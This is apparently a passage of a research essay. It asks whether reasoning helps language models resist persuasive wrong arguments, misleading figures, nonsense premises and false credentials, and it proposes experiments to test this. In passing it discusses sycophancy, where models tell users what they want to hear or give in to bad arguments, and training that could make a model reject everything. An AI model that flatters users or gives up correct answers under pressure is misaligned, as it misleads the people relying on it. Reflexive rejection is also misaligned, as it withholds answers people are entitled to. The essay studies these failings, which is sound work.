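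Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 exam questions right, and someone then argues against each of its answers. If reasoning makes the model 10 percentage points less likely to abandon any answer, right or wrong, it will keep 8 more correct answers and 2 more wrong ones. Reasoning will look beneficial even though the model is no better at judging arguments. In a subject where the model gets only 20 questions right, the same change would preserve 2 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones.

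The coherence account describes the same pattern in people, as in the climate experiments. Researchers could test for this pattern in models by including questions that the target model first got wrong and giving it arguments for the right answer. Reasoning models would change their answers more often in those cases if they had better judgment, and less often if they were stubborn.

The order of the answers is a smaller concern. The correct answer was always option A and the persuader's answer was always option D, so a model's bias toward a particular letter could affect the rates. When the researchers swapped the two, the overall rates changed but the differences between models stayed much the same.

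### Misleading information

Reasoning did not help the models in Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats to discount impossible statistics, which looks less encouraging than the persuasion study's results. The two results are compatible, because the models had different means of checking what they were told. A model that is given a bad argument about an exam question can work out the answer for itself, but it can't work out what share of customers a company keeps when the only information about the company is in the chat.

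This difference suggests that reasoning should protect models against misleading information mainly when they could have answered correctly without that information. It would help less with documents about a particular customer, patient or company, yet supplying such information is the main reason to give a model documents. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would show the same models the same false claim twice, once when they have enough information to contradict it and once when they don't.

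### Longer thinking and different training

Differences between models on BullshitBench are far larger than the effect of reasoning within a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of clear rejections was 48 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.1's, while switching on reasoning changed the average score of Anthropic's models by about 2% of the scale. Rejection rate and average score are different measures, but no plausible conversion between them would make the two differences similar in size.

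Size doesn't explain much of this either. Arena found that larger models generally did better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), rejected only 13% of the questions, while Qwen 3.5, at little more than half that size, rejected 78%. Arena concludes that companies can train models to detect nonsense, and that the ability doesn't simply come with scale or reasoning.

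Ashita Orbis points to a plausible reason for Anthropic's lead. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be honest with people even when they won't like the answer, and the company's research on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) includes examples in which a model respectfully disagrees with a false premise. But other companies may train for the same thing without publishing it, and a new model differs from its predecessor in many ways. To isolate the effect of this training, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model and include examples of questioned premises for only one of them.

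Imitating Claude doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model to question premises. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained models on large numbers of exchanges with Claude. According to Orbis, these companies' models averaged 0.646 on BullshitBench, almost the same as the 0.656 of models with no known connection to Claude. Perhaps the exchanges were mostly about programming and other tasks with sound premises, so they contained few objections for the models to learn from.

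Training of this kind could also make a model too sceptical. A developer who rewarded a model only for rejecting nonsense might produce one that, like Tk-Instruct, gives low ratings to every kind of statement. The training examples, like the tests, would therefore need to include strange questions that deserve an answer.

Reasoning may still matter once a model has learned to question premises. Most of the models that reasoning helped on BullshitBench were from Anthropic, Qwen and xAI, whose best models were also among the highest scorers. Reasoning may amplify a model's trained response to a doubtful question, leading to clearer objections or more elaborate answers. But the average gain for Claude is so small that this is only a possibility. Training two copies of a model, as above, and then testing each with reasoning on and off would show whether this is true.

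### Stated purposes and credentials

There is little direct evidence on false purposes and credentials. None of the tests above switches a model's reasoning on and off while varying who the user claims to be or why they want something. The closest is Basta and colleagues' work on citations that models couldn't check. Like Dr Smith's title, a citation lends authority, but here it supports a claim about an exam question rather than a request.

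High scores on BullshitBench are also a poor guide to how a model would treat a false credential. The benchmark's questions are incoherent, so a model can reject them from their text alone. But a stranger can claim to be a nurse and ask what a nurse might ask without saying anything incoherent. A model that rejected every nonsense question might still believe the stranger, and believing such claims would usually be right, since most people who say they are nurses probably are.

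The persuasion study is more relevant in one respect, because its targets gave in more often when the message was longer, even if the extra text meant nothing. If models treat requests in the same way, a long justification might make a false purpose more convincing. But the result may not carry over, because a wrong answer to an exam question harms nobody, and developers train models to be careful with requests that could do harm.

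A useful experiment could use only harmless requests. Every user would claim to be an accountant. Some would ask an ordinary accounting question, and others would ask something any accountant would know, which is a clue that the claim is false. Researchers could vary how obvious the clue is and run each model with reasoning on and off to see whether reasoning helps it use the clue. Responses to the users who ask ordinary questions would show whether reasoning just makes the model more likely to reject all such claims.

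An experiment testing whether reasoning helps a model tell true claims from false ones would need to be larger than BullshitBench. Suppose a model accepts 30% of false claims without reasoning and 20% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 300 false claims in each condition if they used separate sets, or somewhat fewer if the model judged the same claims both times. They would also need a similar number of true claims.
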